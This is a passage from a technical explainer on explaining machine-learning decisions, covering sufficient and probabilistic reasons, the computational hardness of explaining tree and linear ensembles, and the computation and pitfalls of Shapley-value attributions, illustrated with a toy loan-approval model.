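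Freeing many features at once would take fewer calls, but checking each feature separately doesn't show that they can safely be freed together. For the applicant (1,1,1), freeing either A or B alone is harmless, but freeing both lets the lender refuse her. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by computing linear bounds on the network's outputs. Under these bounds, each pixel of an image has its own worst-case contribution, as in a linear model. The software adds the contributions and frees a batch of pixels if their total cannot change the class. Because the bounds are cautious, the method never certifies a false reason, but it may keep pixels that don't matter. An exact verifier can then remove some of those.

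The method was faster than the previous best tool, VERIX+, on four networks that classify handwritten digits or traffic signs. For a convolutional digit network, it cut the average size of a reason from 160 pixels to 114 and the time per image from 57 seconds to 34, including the exact final step. For a convolutional traffic-sign network, it took 7 seconds without that step, compared with 185 for VERIX+, and gave slightly smaller reasons. For one of the four networks, its reasons were larger than those from VERIX+, at 333 pixels compared with 313.

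These running times are practical, but the guarantee is much weaker than the definition of a sufficient reason requires. In the digit experiments, each free pixel could change by at most 5% of the range from black to white. A reason of 114 pixels therefore guarantees the prediction only when the other pixels change slightly, not when they are replaced with arbitrary values. For a borrower, the equivalent would be "with your income and payment record, we would still have approved you if your credit history had been a month shorter."

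Larger networks require further compromises. Boumazouza and colleagues also explain a residual network, for which exact methods alone are intractable, but their bounds get looser with depth. De Palma and colleagues define a reason partly by what the verifier can prove, and explain networks with hundreds of thousands of non-linear units.

In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) use a test that needs less computation. They leave some pixels visible, cover the rest of the image with a chosen masking value, and check whether the classifier still gives the original label. Computing all their types of explanation takes about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50, a standard image classifier. In one example, a patch of a photograph was enough for the label "ladybug". Uncovering at most 20 more pixels changed the label to a young newt,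 although the whole photograph was labelled "ladybug". The patch passes the masking test but is not a sufficient reason in the strict sense, because filling in the other pixels as in the newt image changes the label.

### Settling for "almost always"

A borrower might be satisfied with entries that lead to approval 95 times out of 100. Strict sufficiency can also be useless. For example, if a model outputs whether the number of yeses on a form is odd, the only sufficient reason is the entire form. A probabilistic sufficient reason relaxes the requirement to a threshold δ. A set of entries S qualifies if filling in the other entries at random gives the original prediction with probability at least δ. Setting δ = 1 gives the strict definition.

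In the earlier table, {A} is a sufficient reason at the 75 per cent level for the applicant (1,1,0), if all completions are equally likely. This is shorter than {A, B}, but also holding C fixed lowers the probability from 75 to 50 per cent, because C is a vote against her. The probability is therefore not monotone, unlike strict sufficiency, where holding more features fixed never destroys a guarantee.

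The one-at-a-time method relied on the property that if a set of features meets the threshold, any larger set containing it does too. This no longer holds. Arenas and colleagues give a three-feature example that amounts to a model which approves everyone except people with exactly two yeses. For the input (1,1,1) and a threshold of 5/8, holding all three features makes approval certain. Freeing any one of them lowers the probability to 1/2, so the method stops and returns all three. But with no features held, the model approves five of the eight possible inputs, so the empty set already meets the threshold.

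Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can find even a subset-minimal probabilistic reason for every decision tree and threshold. Relaxing the guarantee therefore makes the task harder, because a subset-minimal reason that strictly guarantees the prediction is easy to find. The difficulty lies in the search, since *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that checking a given set of features is fast for a tree.

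Freeing features one at a time does work for a tree if, as with the three-vote lender, changing a no to a yes can never turn an approval into a refusal. A bank could require its tree to have this property. Arenas and colleagues also translate the general problem into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that is often fast on practical NP-complete problems. They report that this works on practical instances.

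Arenas and colleagues calculate probabilities by assuming that features are independent and that each is equally likely to be true or false, but real borrowers with steady incomes probably miss fewer payments. A lender that used realistic frequencies for combinations of features could get a different reason for the same decision by the same model.

### Reasons for a model's behaviour as a whole

A strict global explanation, which must cover all cases instead of one, is too demanding. According to Bassan, Huang and Katz, who draw on *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), only one subset-minimal set of features is sufficient for every input at once, and it contains every feature that ever makes a difference. For the three-vote lender, that set contains all three features.

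Bassan, Huang and Katz show that the probabilistic version is much easier globally than locally. They define the global value of a set S of features as how often two applicants get the same decision when the first is picked at random and the second is picked at random from those who match the first on S. For the three-vote lender, with all eight applicants equally likely, this value never falls as features are added: it is 50 per cent with no features, 62.5 with any one, 75 with any two, and 100 with all three.

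One can see why by adding C to {A} for the four applicants with a steady income. The applicant (1,1,0) loses 25 percentage points, as before, but each of the other three gains 25. Losses for some applicants always come with gains at least as large for others. Among applicants who match on S, suppose a further feature splits off shares P₁ and P₀, with approval rates g₁ and g₀. The value for that group then rises by

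2 × P₁ × P₀ × (g₁ − g₀)²

A square is never negative, so learning another feature cannot hurt on average, and the global value is monotone for any distribution of applicants. So if no single feature can be removed without violating the threshold, no larger group can be removed either, and the one-at-a-time method gives a subset-minimal reason.

Computing the average could still involve every possible input. Bassan, Huang and Katz avoid this by averaging over a fixed dataset, such as 10,000 past applicants. The software runs the model once on each row and compares the rows that match. This takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions quickly, including a neural network or a tree ensemble. Computing the corresponding local reasons remains NP-hard for both kinds of model, even on a fixed dataset.

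Finding a smallest global reason is harder, but an approximate answer is possible if the features are also independent. For contrastive reasons, the global value measures how often the decision changes when the features in S vary and the others stay fixed. For the lender, it is 25 per cent for one feature, 37.5 for two and 50 for three. These shrinking gains are called submodularity. Adding the most useful feature at each step then works well, because a feature that adds little now cannot add much more later. The resulting set is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For sufficient reasons, the gains grow instead (12.5, 12.5 and then 25 points for the lender), which is called supermodularity, and the guarantee is weaker. For local reasons, neither property holds, and no bounded guarantee is possible unless P equals NP.

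These global reasons are of little use to an individual borrower. Income and payment record together have a global value of 75 per cent for the three-vote lender, but that is an average over applicants who have both or neither, whose outcome is certain, and applicants who have just one, whose outcome is a 50 per cent chance. A fixed dataset can also make a reason look better than it is. If no two past applicants had exactly the same income, each one matches only themselves on income, and income alone gets a perfect score even if the model ignores it. Grouping incomes into bands would prevent this, but the reason would then depend on the choice of bands.

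## Why combining simple models makes explanation expensive

One can check a sufficient reason for a single tree by walking down its branches, and for a linear model by ranking its features. Neither shortcut works when several such models vote. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, called them "A+ predictors" but gave them an F for interpretability, according to *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025). Bassan and colleagues make the contrast between single models and ensembles precise by comparing the work needed to explain each.

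Five explanation tasks are harder for an ensemble of trees than for a single tree. Checking a given sufficient reason takes polynomial time for one tree but is coNP-complete for an ensemble. Finding a smallest contrastive reason goes from polynomial time to NP-complete, and finding a smallest sufficient reason goes from NP-complete to Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Counting completions goes from polynomial time to #P-complete, and computing exact Shapley values becomes #P-hard. The tasks fall into the same classes for ensembles of linear models, even though the first three take polynomial time for a single linear model.

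Barceló and co-authors found the same complexity classes for neural networks, so by this measure a vote among trees is as hard to explain as a neural network.

### What the vote adds

The difficulty comes from features that several trees share. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three small trees that decide by majority vote whether an orchid is a Cattleya. The features are fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth (new shoots branch off sideways). For an orchid with all four, fragrance and sympodial growth together are a sufficient reason for the classification, because at least two trees vote yes whatever values the other two features take.

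However, they are not always the same two trees, so someone who checked the trees one at a time would not see that fragrance and sympodial growth guarantee a majority, and would hold a third feature fixed unnecessarily. Finding the guarantee requires working out which votes can occur together for the same orchid. This is easy with three trees, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as trees are added.

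### How simple trees can hide a hard puzzle

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, show how to turn a logical formula into a forest. Their formula is true if at least one of n conditions holds, and each condition lists some features and the values they must have. The construction has two steps:

1. For each condition, build a tree that votes yes if the whole condition holds and no otherwise.
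2. Add n − 1 trees that have a single leaf and always vote yes.

The forest has 2n − 1 trees, so a majority is n votes. The constant trees always give n − 1 yes votes, and any condition that holds adds the one still needed. The forest therefore outputs yes exactly when the formula is true.

Sudoku shows how much difficulty a forest of small trees can hide. The forest takes 729 yes-or-no features, one for each statement such as "the top-left cell contains a 5". It has 7,371 trees that each use at most nine tests to check for one way to break the rules, either an empty cell or a digit that appears twice in the same row, column or box. Another 7,370 trees are constant. The forest answers yes, meaning "invalid", for every grid except a correctly completed one.

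If the forest receives a newspaper puzzle with 30 printed digits and 51 blank cells, it outputs "invalid" because of the blanks. The printed digits are a sufficient reason for this output only if every way of filling in the blanks breaks a rule, meaning the puzzle has no solution. Checking whether they are sufficient is therefore as hard as proving that a Sudoku has no solution. Finding a smallest contrastive reason is as hard as solving the puzzle, because if there is a solution, the smallest change that makes the grid valid is to write in the 51 missing digits. Computers solve ordinary Sudokus almost instantly, but the construction also works for larger grids, and no known method solves all of those quickly.

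Many of the hardness proofs by Ordyniak and colleagues rest on a similar question, which they call the homogeneous model problem, of whether a model classifies every possible case the same way. Everything inside the Sudoku forest is visible and each tree is trivial to read, but this doesn't help much in answering that question.

Audemard and colleagues' proof that finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for forests had a gap. It started from the problem of picking as few clauses of a formula as possible so that they contradict each other. Each clause got an extra feature, and holding that feature fixed was meant to correspond to picking the clause. Bassan and colleagues point out that a sufficient reason may also fix some of the formula's original features, which breaks the correspondence. Their own proof starts from a different problem and first rewrites the formula so that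 it contains only features that can appear in the answer. It establishes Σ₂ᴾ-completeness for both forests and ensembles of linear models.

### Smaller models and fewer models

In the worst case, a lender cannot make an ensemble easier to explain by making each base model tiny. Adding some helper features lets one rewrite any formula of the kind above so that each condition involves only three features, and the resulting forest of three-test trees is just as hard to explain. Bassan and colleagues prove that all the tasks they study stay hard even when every base model has a constant size.

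Using fewer models doesn't help with linear models either, because checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete even with two. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. Suppose each feature records whether a customer buys a certain item in a shop. One linear model votes yes if the basket costs more than £1,000, and the other votes yes if it costs less. If a tie counts as a yes, the pair outputs no only when the basket costs exactly £1,000. Deciding whether such a basket exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

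This example is hard only if the prices have many digits, because a program can list every possible total when they have few. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is already Σ₂ᴾ-complete with five linear models. Mixed ensembles, which Erickson and co-authors found the most accurate on tabular data, have the same problem if they include two linear models.

In a tree ensemble, by contrast, each applicant reaches exactly one leaf in every tree, so software can go through every combination of one leaf per tree. For each combination, it checks whether the tests on the paths are compatible and, if they are, counts the votes. With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most mᵏ combinations. The three-vote lender has three trees with two leaves each, so it has 2³ = 8 combinations, one for each possible applicant. A forest of 100 trees with 8 leaves each has up to 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is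 far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

If the number of trees is fixed, mᵏ grows only polynomially with the size of the trees. Software can then check a sufficient reason, find a subset-minimal one, find a smallest contrastive reason and count completions in polynomial time. Finding a smallest sufficient reason remains NP-hard, as it is for a single tree. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can remove the number of trees from the exponent, so each extra tree can multiply the work by the number of its leaves.

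Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter, because fewer trees can produce fewer combinations of leaves. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have at most a billion combinations, while the same 3,000 leaves spread over 375 trees have up to 10³³⁸. But a forest of three trees loses most of the averaging that makes forests accurate.

Combining neural networks adds no difficulty of this kind, because an ensemble of networks is itself a network. Suppose three networks each output a vote of 0 or 1, and call the sum of the votes s. Two more units can compute the majority:

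ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2)

A majority vote among three networks is 1 if s, the number of networks that output 1, is 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Placing the networks side by side and adding the units that compute this vote gives a single network only slightly larger than the three together. Any method for explaining a network can therefore explain the ensemble with a similar amount of computation. This approach fails for trees, since merging them can produce an enormous tree, and for linear models, since a vote among them may not be linear. But it gives networks little advantage, because explaining a single network already involves all the difficulty that voting adds to trees.

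### Replacing a forest with one tree

If one tree is easier to explain than many, a lender could convert its forest into a single tree and explain that instead. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) look for the smallest tree that makes the same prediction as a given forest for every possible input. They prove that finding this tree is NP-hard, and that even checking whether a proposed tree matches the forest is NP-hard.

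The algorithm starts from the cut-offs that the forest uses, such as "income above £30,000". These cut-offs divide the possible inputs into boxes, and the forest's prediction is constant inside each box. The algorithm finds the best tree for each block of boxes from the best trees for smaller blocks. The final tree's depth is at most the sum of the original trees' depths, and it equals that sum for some specially designed forests.

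Vidal and colleagues tested the algorithm on six datasets, using forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The table gives average numbers of leaves. Minimising the new tree's depth gives very different results from minimising its number of leaves.

| Dataset | Whole forest | Equivalent tree, least depth | Equivalent tree, fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
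| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| Average of all six | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

Ten trees of eight leaves each have over a billion leaf combinations, so even the breast-cancer trees are much smaller than the worst case. For COMPAS and FICO, the best single tree has fewer leaves than the forest it replaces. But these forests are small, and their continuous features were grouped into ten bands. Minimising the number of leaves took about four minutes on average and 23 minutes for breast cancer, and the time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version of the algorithm takes 0.3 seconds on average and still matches the forest exactly, but its trees have about 20 per cent more leaves than the minimum.

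The last column gives the results after the software removes every split that has no training cases on one side. The pruned tree's average accuracy is 80.3 per cent, compared with 80.4 for the forest, but it no longer matches the forest for every possible input. Some of the removed branches concern impossible people, such as pregnant men. Others may concern a borrower unlike anyone in the lender's records, and for that borrower the pruned tree may explain a decision that the forest did not make. The lender can avoid this by using the pruned tree instead of the forest to make its decisions.

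Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, convert forests into logical circuits, which can reuse parts that a tree would have to repeat. In their main comparison, each forest took at most about seven seconds to convert, but the resulting circuits don't make it easy to extract the reasons for a prediction. Building a form that does took up to 53 minutes per class, for a wine dataset and a forest of only 25 trees, and the result had about 2.6 million nodes.

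Once such a circuit exists, software can list every subset-minimal sufficient reason for a decision. The list is short for most datasets, but for ionosphere, a radar dataset with 34 features, it has 761 entries on average, even though the forest has only 16 trees. The smallest contrastive reasons, which are the smallest sets of features that can be changed to flip a decision, contain fewer than two features on average for every dataset.

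### How solvers perform on trained forests

Izza and Marques-Silva use a SAT solver to find one reason for one decision, such as a borrower's, without converting the whole forest. They translate every path in every tree into an if-then statement, add a count of the votes, and require the prediction to differ from the actual one. With some features held fixed, the solver looks for values for the other features that meet all of these conditions. If it proves that there are none, the fixed features are a sufficient reason. Freeing features one at a time then gives a subset-minimal reason, as it does for a single tree.

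They tested this on 32 datasets with 4 to 64 features, using forests of 100 trees that were three to eight levels deep. On a laptop, the average time per explanation was under a second for all but three datasets. The slowest, with 64 features and ten classes, took 2.8 seconds on average and 14.6 at worst. Anchor, a popular tool whose explanations come with no guarantee, took about 14 times as long on average across the datasets.

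These times are much shorter than the theory might suggest. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that recognising a subset-minimal sufficient reason for a forest is complete for Dᴾ, a class of problems that combine a coNP question with an NP question. Here the coNP question is whether the set is sufficient, and the NP question is whether it stops being sufficient whichever feature is freed. Trained forests are evidently much easier to explain than forests built to encode hard problems. The experiments don't show why, so they give little basis for predicting how long a forest with thousands of features would take.

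Smallest sufficient reasons are harder to find. Audemard and colleagues gave their software ten minutes for each of 250 cases from each of 15 datasets, and it found a smallest sufficient reason for only ten cases, all from COMPAS. The increase in complexity from Dᴾ to Σ₂ᴾ therefore matters in practice, at least with the solvers of 2021. A borrower can get a reason with no redundant entries within seconds, but may never learn whether a shorter one exists.

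As a compromise, Audemard and colleagues propose majority reasons, which they call "majoritary reasons". A majority reason guarantees the individual votes of more than half the trees, and dropping any of its features would break that guarantee. For the orchid, each majority reason has three features, such as fragrance, large flowers and sympodial growth. Fragrance and sympodial growth alone would guarantee the forest's decision, but the trees making up the majority would differ from case to case. Software can find a majority reason quickly by dropping features one at a time, because it only has to check each tree separately. The forest's decision is still strictly guaranteed, since most of its trees keep voting the same way. However, a majority reason can contain many more features than a sufficient reason needs.

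In the tests, majority reasons were usually slightly shorter than the sufficient reasons the solver found, even though every majority reason contains a sufficient one. The comparison may have been uneven, because the software tried 50 random orders for each majority reason and kept the shortest result, but apparently ran the solver only once for each sufficient reason.

Finding a smallest majority reason is NP-complete, which is easier than Σ₂ᴾ-complete but still too hard for some forests. The software found smallest majority reasons for a forest of 25 trees that predicts whether students will find jobs, but it could not do so within ten minutes for a forest of 85 trees that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s using 5,000 features. For the larger forest, stopping the search after ten seconds still gave reasons much shorter than the sufficient reasons from the solver.

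All these guarantees cover only the predicted class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes this limit for boosted trees, which add up a score before applying a cut-off. If a lender approves anyone who scores above 50, a sufficient reason for an approval at 95 may guarantee a score of only 51. This doesn't matter to a borrower who only wants the loan, but it could be expensive for one whose interest rate depends on the score.

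## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

A sufficient reason lists features but doesn't show how much each one contributed, which a borrower may want to know if her interest rate depends on a score. The usual way to divide a prediction among its features is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s as a way to share a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. For a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The results are often called SHAP scores, after the most popular software for computing them.

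The method needs a value function, v(S), which gives the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. For the three-vote lender and the applicant (1,1,0), the shares of approved completions listed earlier can serve as v(S). The share is 1/2 when no features are known and 1 when all three are. Revealing the features one at a time changes the expected output, and how much each feature changes it depends on the order. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its change over all orders.

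| Order of revealing | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | +1/4 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| B, A, C | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| C, A, B | +1/4 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| C, B, A | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| Average | +1/3 | +1/3 | −1/6 |

The general formula for feature i, with n features, is a sum over every set S that leaves out i:

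φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change from adding i to S.

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the full prediction and the starting value. Here, 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/2.
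- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same score.
- Null feature: a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

This uniqueness holds only once someone has chosen a value function, and there are several to choose from.

### What it means to remove a feature

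Most models need a value for every feature, so computing v(S) requires a rule for filling in the unknown ones. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compare three such rules in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. Baseline SHAP copies the missing values from a single reference case. Interventional SHAP draws them from the population, ignoring any link with the known features, and averages the model's outputs. Conditional SHAP averages the outputs over people who share the applicant's known values.

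The scores above assume that all eight possible applicants are equally likely, in which case the interventional and conditional rules agree. If the lender instead compares the applicant with a single reference, the scores depend on which reference it chooses. Suppose it chooses (0,0,0), who has no steady income, a missed payment and a short credit history. The decision switches to approval only once A and B are both known, so whichever comes second gets the full score, and each averages 1/2. C gets 0 because the applicant's credit history is the same as the reference's.

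| Compared with | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight applicants, averaged | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| (0,0,0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her short credit history counted against her compared with the average applicant, but not compared with someone whose history is also short. Both statements are correct, and only the reference differs between them, not the model or the applicant. A score quoted without its reference is therefore as ambiguous as an everyday "why" question without its foil.

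The interventional and conditional rules disagree when features are linked. Suppose a model approves everyone with a steady income and ignores home ownership, but half of the lender's applicants have both and the other half have neither. For an applicant with both, interventional SHAP gives 1/2 to income and 0 to home ownership. Conditional SHAP gives 1/4 to each, because knowing either one is enough to predict the decision. Conditional SHAP thus credits a feature the model never uses. Interventional SHAP avoids this, but it has to run the model on homeowners without a steady income, who don't exist in the lender's data. According to Marzouk and colleagues, the most popular SHAP algorithms usually compute interventional values.

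### Why exact scores are expensive

With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, and each v(S) can itself be an average over many inputs.

There is probably no fast way to compute Shapley values for neural networks in general. The three scores for the applicant (1,1,0) add up to 1/2. By the efficiency axiom, subtracting this sum from the prediction, 1, gives the share of all possible applicants whom the lender approves, which is 1/2, or four out of eight. Counting approved applicants was the earlier example of a #P problem, so a fast method for Shapley values would also be a fast method for counting. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that the converse also holds if features are independent, so computing the scores is then exactly as hard as computing the model's average output.

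Using a single reference avoids the averaging, but there are still up to 2ⁿ mixtures of the applicant and the reference. Marzouk and colleagues prove that baseline SHAP, which uses a single reference, is hard to compute for several kinds of neural network.

### Why a sum of trees is easy and a vote is hard

Bassan and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values for tree ensembles is #P-hard. This result is compatible with TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm that computes exact values for large ensembles in polynomial time, because the two concern different outputs.

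A boosted model's score is the sum of its trees' outputs, so by the additivity axiom, a feature's Shapley value for the score is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees. Computing interventional Shapley values for one tree takes polynomial time, and computing them for 500 trees of similar size takes about 500 times as long.

A vote applies a cut-off to the sum of the trees' outputs, so the scores for the decision can't be found by adding up scores for each tree. In the three-vote lender example, the number of yes votes is A + B + C, which averages 1.5 and is 2 for the applicant (1,1,0). The scores for the number of votes are 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and −1/2 for C, and each can be calculated from one tree. The scores for the decision are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6. C matters as much as A to the count but only half as much to the decision, which can't be worked out from any single tree.

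Marzouk and colleagues prove that scoring the features behind a forest's majority vote is hard even against a single reference. Their construction works like the Sudoku forest, with one small tree for each clause of a logical formula, except that the constant trees vote no. Every clause tree also tests one extra feature, so a yes majority requires every clause to be true and that feature to be 1. When the input is all ones and the reference is all zeros, mixtures of the two include every possible input, so the extra feature scores above zero exactly when some input makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an input exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

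A neural network's output is also a weighted sum, but its terms are the units in the last hidden layer. Each of those units applies a ReLU to a sum, which makes the output hard to divide among the inputs, as a cut-off does.

TreeSHAP's speed also depends on how it fills in missing features. Computing conditional SHAP values with a distribution taken from a dataset is NP-hard even for one decision tree. A lender that uses TreeSHAP on a boosted model to give reasons for refusing an applicant is explaining the applicant's score, which is not quite the same as explaining the refusal.

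### What KernelSHAP and LIME estimate

For other models, most people use estimates. KernelSHAP evaluates v(S) for a sample of feature sets and fits a linear model that predicts v(S) from which features are in S. It weights the sets so that the fitted coefficients would exactly equal the Shapley values if it used every set. With a sample, the coefficients are estimates with no guarantee of accuracy.

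LIME, another popular tool, also fits a linear model but does not aim at Shapley values. It randomly alters the case, runs the model on each altered version, and gives more weight to versions closer to the original. Its coefficients describe how the model behaves near the case, and they depend on what counts as near, much as Shapley values depend on the reference. For the applicant (1,1,0), suppose LIME tries all eight versions of the form. If it weights them equally, each yes adds 1/2, so the short credit history counts 1/2 against her. If it gives almost all the weight to her own form and versions with one change, income and payment record get 1 each and credit history gets 0.

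In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP software's results with exact Shapley values on six small datasets, each with six to ten yes-or-no features. SHAP ranked all the features correctly in only 113 of 3,200 cases. The same check was impossible for a neural network with many more features because computing the exact values was infeasible.

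### Exact scores for neural networks

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) extended that reach with techniques from network verification. Its algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on the change that a feature can make for a whole group of feature sets at once. It multiplies these bounds by the group's total weight in the Shapley formula and adds up the results for all groups, which gives a range certain to contain the true score. If the range is too wide, the algorithm splits a group into the sets that contain some other feature and those that don't.

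C's score for the applicant (1,1,0) can illustrate the steps, assuming that the bounds are as tight as possible.

1. C changes the expected output by −1/4 or 0, depending on the set, so its score lies between −1/4 and 0.
2. Splitting on A produces two groups, each with half the weight. In the sets without A, C always makes a change of −1/4, so that group is finished and contributes exactly −1/8. The group with A contributes between −1/8 and 0, so the score lies between −1/4 and −1/8.
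3. Splitting the group with A on B leaves {A}, with weight 1/6 and a change of −1/4, and {A, B}, with weight 1/3 and no change. The score is −1/8 − 1/24 = −1/6.

The algorithm saves computation when it can finish a group without splitting it further. In a linear model, adding a feature changes the prediction by the same amount for every set, so the algorithm never needs to split. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its inputs, so the algorithm can finish a group once all its sets fall within one region. To bound a group, the algorithm treats each undecided feature as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the reference value and 1 means the applicant's value. The group then becomes a box of inputs, which network verifiers are built to handle.

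Boetius and colleagues compared this with ExactSHAP, which goes through every set. They explained ten predictions for each dataset, using 100 background cases to fill in missing features. The table gives median times on one graphics processor. A range counts as "within 10%" if its midpoint is off by at most 10 per cent of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Verified SHAP, exact |
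|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (credit) | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | Out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Default (credit cards) | 23 | Out of memory | 127 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | Out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | Out of memory | 37 s | Not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | Out of memory | 13 s | Not reached |

Results for both credit datasets can be computed exactly, although going through every set is still faster for the smaller one. The largest exact result on tabular data, for Auto, covers 2²⁵ sets, or about 34 million. The networks are small. The one for German credit has one hidden layer of eight units, and the one for credit-card defaults has three layers of 64 units.

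The number of features is a poor guide to how hard it is to compute bounds. The algorithm produced useful bounds in 13 seconds for Sonar, which has 60 features. It never produced tight bounds for the datasets on lung cancer, online news popularity and hepatitis C, although the last has only 28 features. The size of the network also mattered less than one might expect. On the mushroom data, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, probably because the larger networks had learned much the same function as the smaller ones.

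The software divided an image of a handwritten 2 into an 8 × 8 grid and computed exactly how much each square contributed to the network's score for "4", with removed squares set to zero. The calculation took 34 seconds, even though there are 2⁶⁴ sets of squares, more than 10¹⁹. It was this fast because the score stayed constant across huge numbers of sets, presumably because much of a digit image is blank and setting a blank square to zero changes nothing. The same calculation for a loan model with 64 features would probably take longer.

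A single run of KernelSHAP is much faster than Verified SHAP but does not estimate its own error. Repeating it 100 times to see how much the estimates vary took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, compared with 25 for the exact values. On the credit-card data the two took about the same time. Even with the largest samples that fitted in memory, KernelSHAP was less accurate than Verified SHAP.

### Scores for features that make no difference

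Exact scores can still mislead. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason. One of their examples is the rule "if x then y else z", which the small trained network described earlier learned. For the input (1,0,1), the rule returns 0 because x is true and y is false, whatever the value of z. Yet z has a Shapley value of 1/8 when all inputs are equally likely. For the input (1,1,1), x gets a score of 0 even though x and y together guarantee the output. The three-vote lender has a milder form of the problem, since C is irrelevant to the approval of (1,1,0) but gets −1/6.

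In a two-feature example from *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), SHAP ranks a feature that has no effect on the prediction above the one that determines it. Converted into pounds, the example could describe a lender that offers £3,000 to anyone with a guarantor. Without a guarantor, it offers £4,000 to people with a steady income and nothing to anyone else. An applicant who has both gets £3,000, and her income does not affect the offer. The average offer over the four possible combinations of the two features is £2,500.

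- Revealing the guarantor first raises the expected offer from £2,500 to £3,000. Revealing it second lowers the offer from £3,500 to £3,000. The average change is zero.
- Revealing the income first raises the expected offer from £2,500 to £3,500. Revealing it second changes nothing. The average change is £500.

The guarantor determines the offer but gets a score of zero, while the income gets all the credit. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a continuous model with the same problem, so it can occur without sudden jumps in the output.

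None of this violates the axioms. They guarantee a score of zero only to a feature that makes no difference to any set, and the income does make a difference when the guarantor is unknown. The £500 is a defensible answer if the applicant asks how her offer came to exceed the average, but a bad one if she wants to know what her offer depends on, which is how many people read the scores. Huang and Marques-Silva quote earlier work on Shapley explanations stating that a feature with no influence on the prediction would score zero. The counterexamples refute that claim, at least if "the prediction" means the one for her rather than the predictions for all applicants.

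The same critics argue that the value function is at fault and that changing it fixes the problem. Létoffé and colleagues set v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient reason and to 0 otherwise, and prove that a feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The guarantor now scores 1 and the income 0. For the three-vote lender, A and B get 1/2 each and C gets 0. But the scores no longer divide up the £3,000, so a borrower cannot learn from them how much money any feature was worth.

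The repaired scores are also harder to compute than ordinary Shapley values. Computing them is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. Some added difficulty was to be expected, because the repaired scores reveal which features are relevant, and deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for those circuits.

A repair that takes less computation keeps the averaging but replaces the model's output with a yes or no for whether the prediction stays the same. On six small trees from earlier work, the SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did. The change doesn't help with models whose output is already a yes or no, so in "if x then y else z", z keeps a score of the same size as before.

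For larger models, Létoffé and colleagues estimate the sufficiency-based scores with a tool called nuSHAP. They compared its ranking of the top five features with the SHAP software's ranking on eleven datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The average ranged from 0.84 for a dataset of irises to 0 for handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is fair for the digits but not for the irises. For complex models, nuSHAP checks whether a set of features is sufficient only against a sample of cases, so it has the same weakness as global reasons computed on a fixed dataset. For example, if nobody else in the sample has a person's income, that income passes as a sufficient reason.

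## Splitting a model into a sum of readable parts

A Shapley value gives each feature a single number, even when several features act jointly. A functional ANOVA (the name comes from "analysis of variance") keeps joint effects separate by writing the whole model as a sum:

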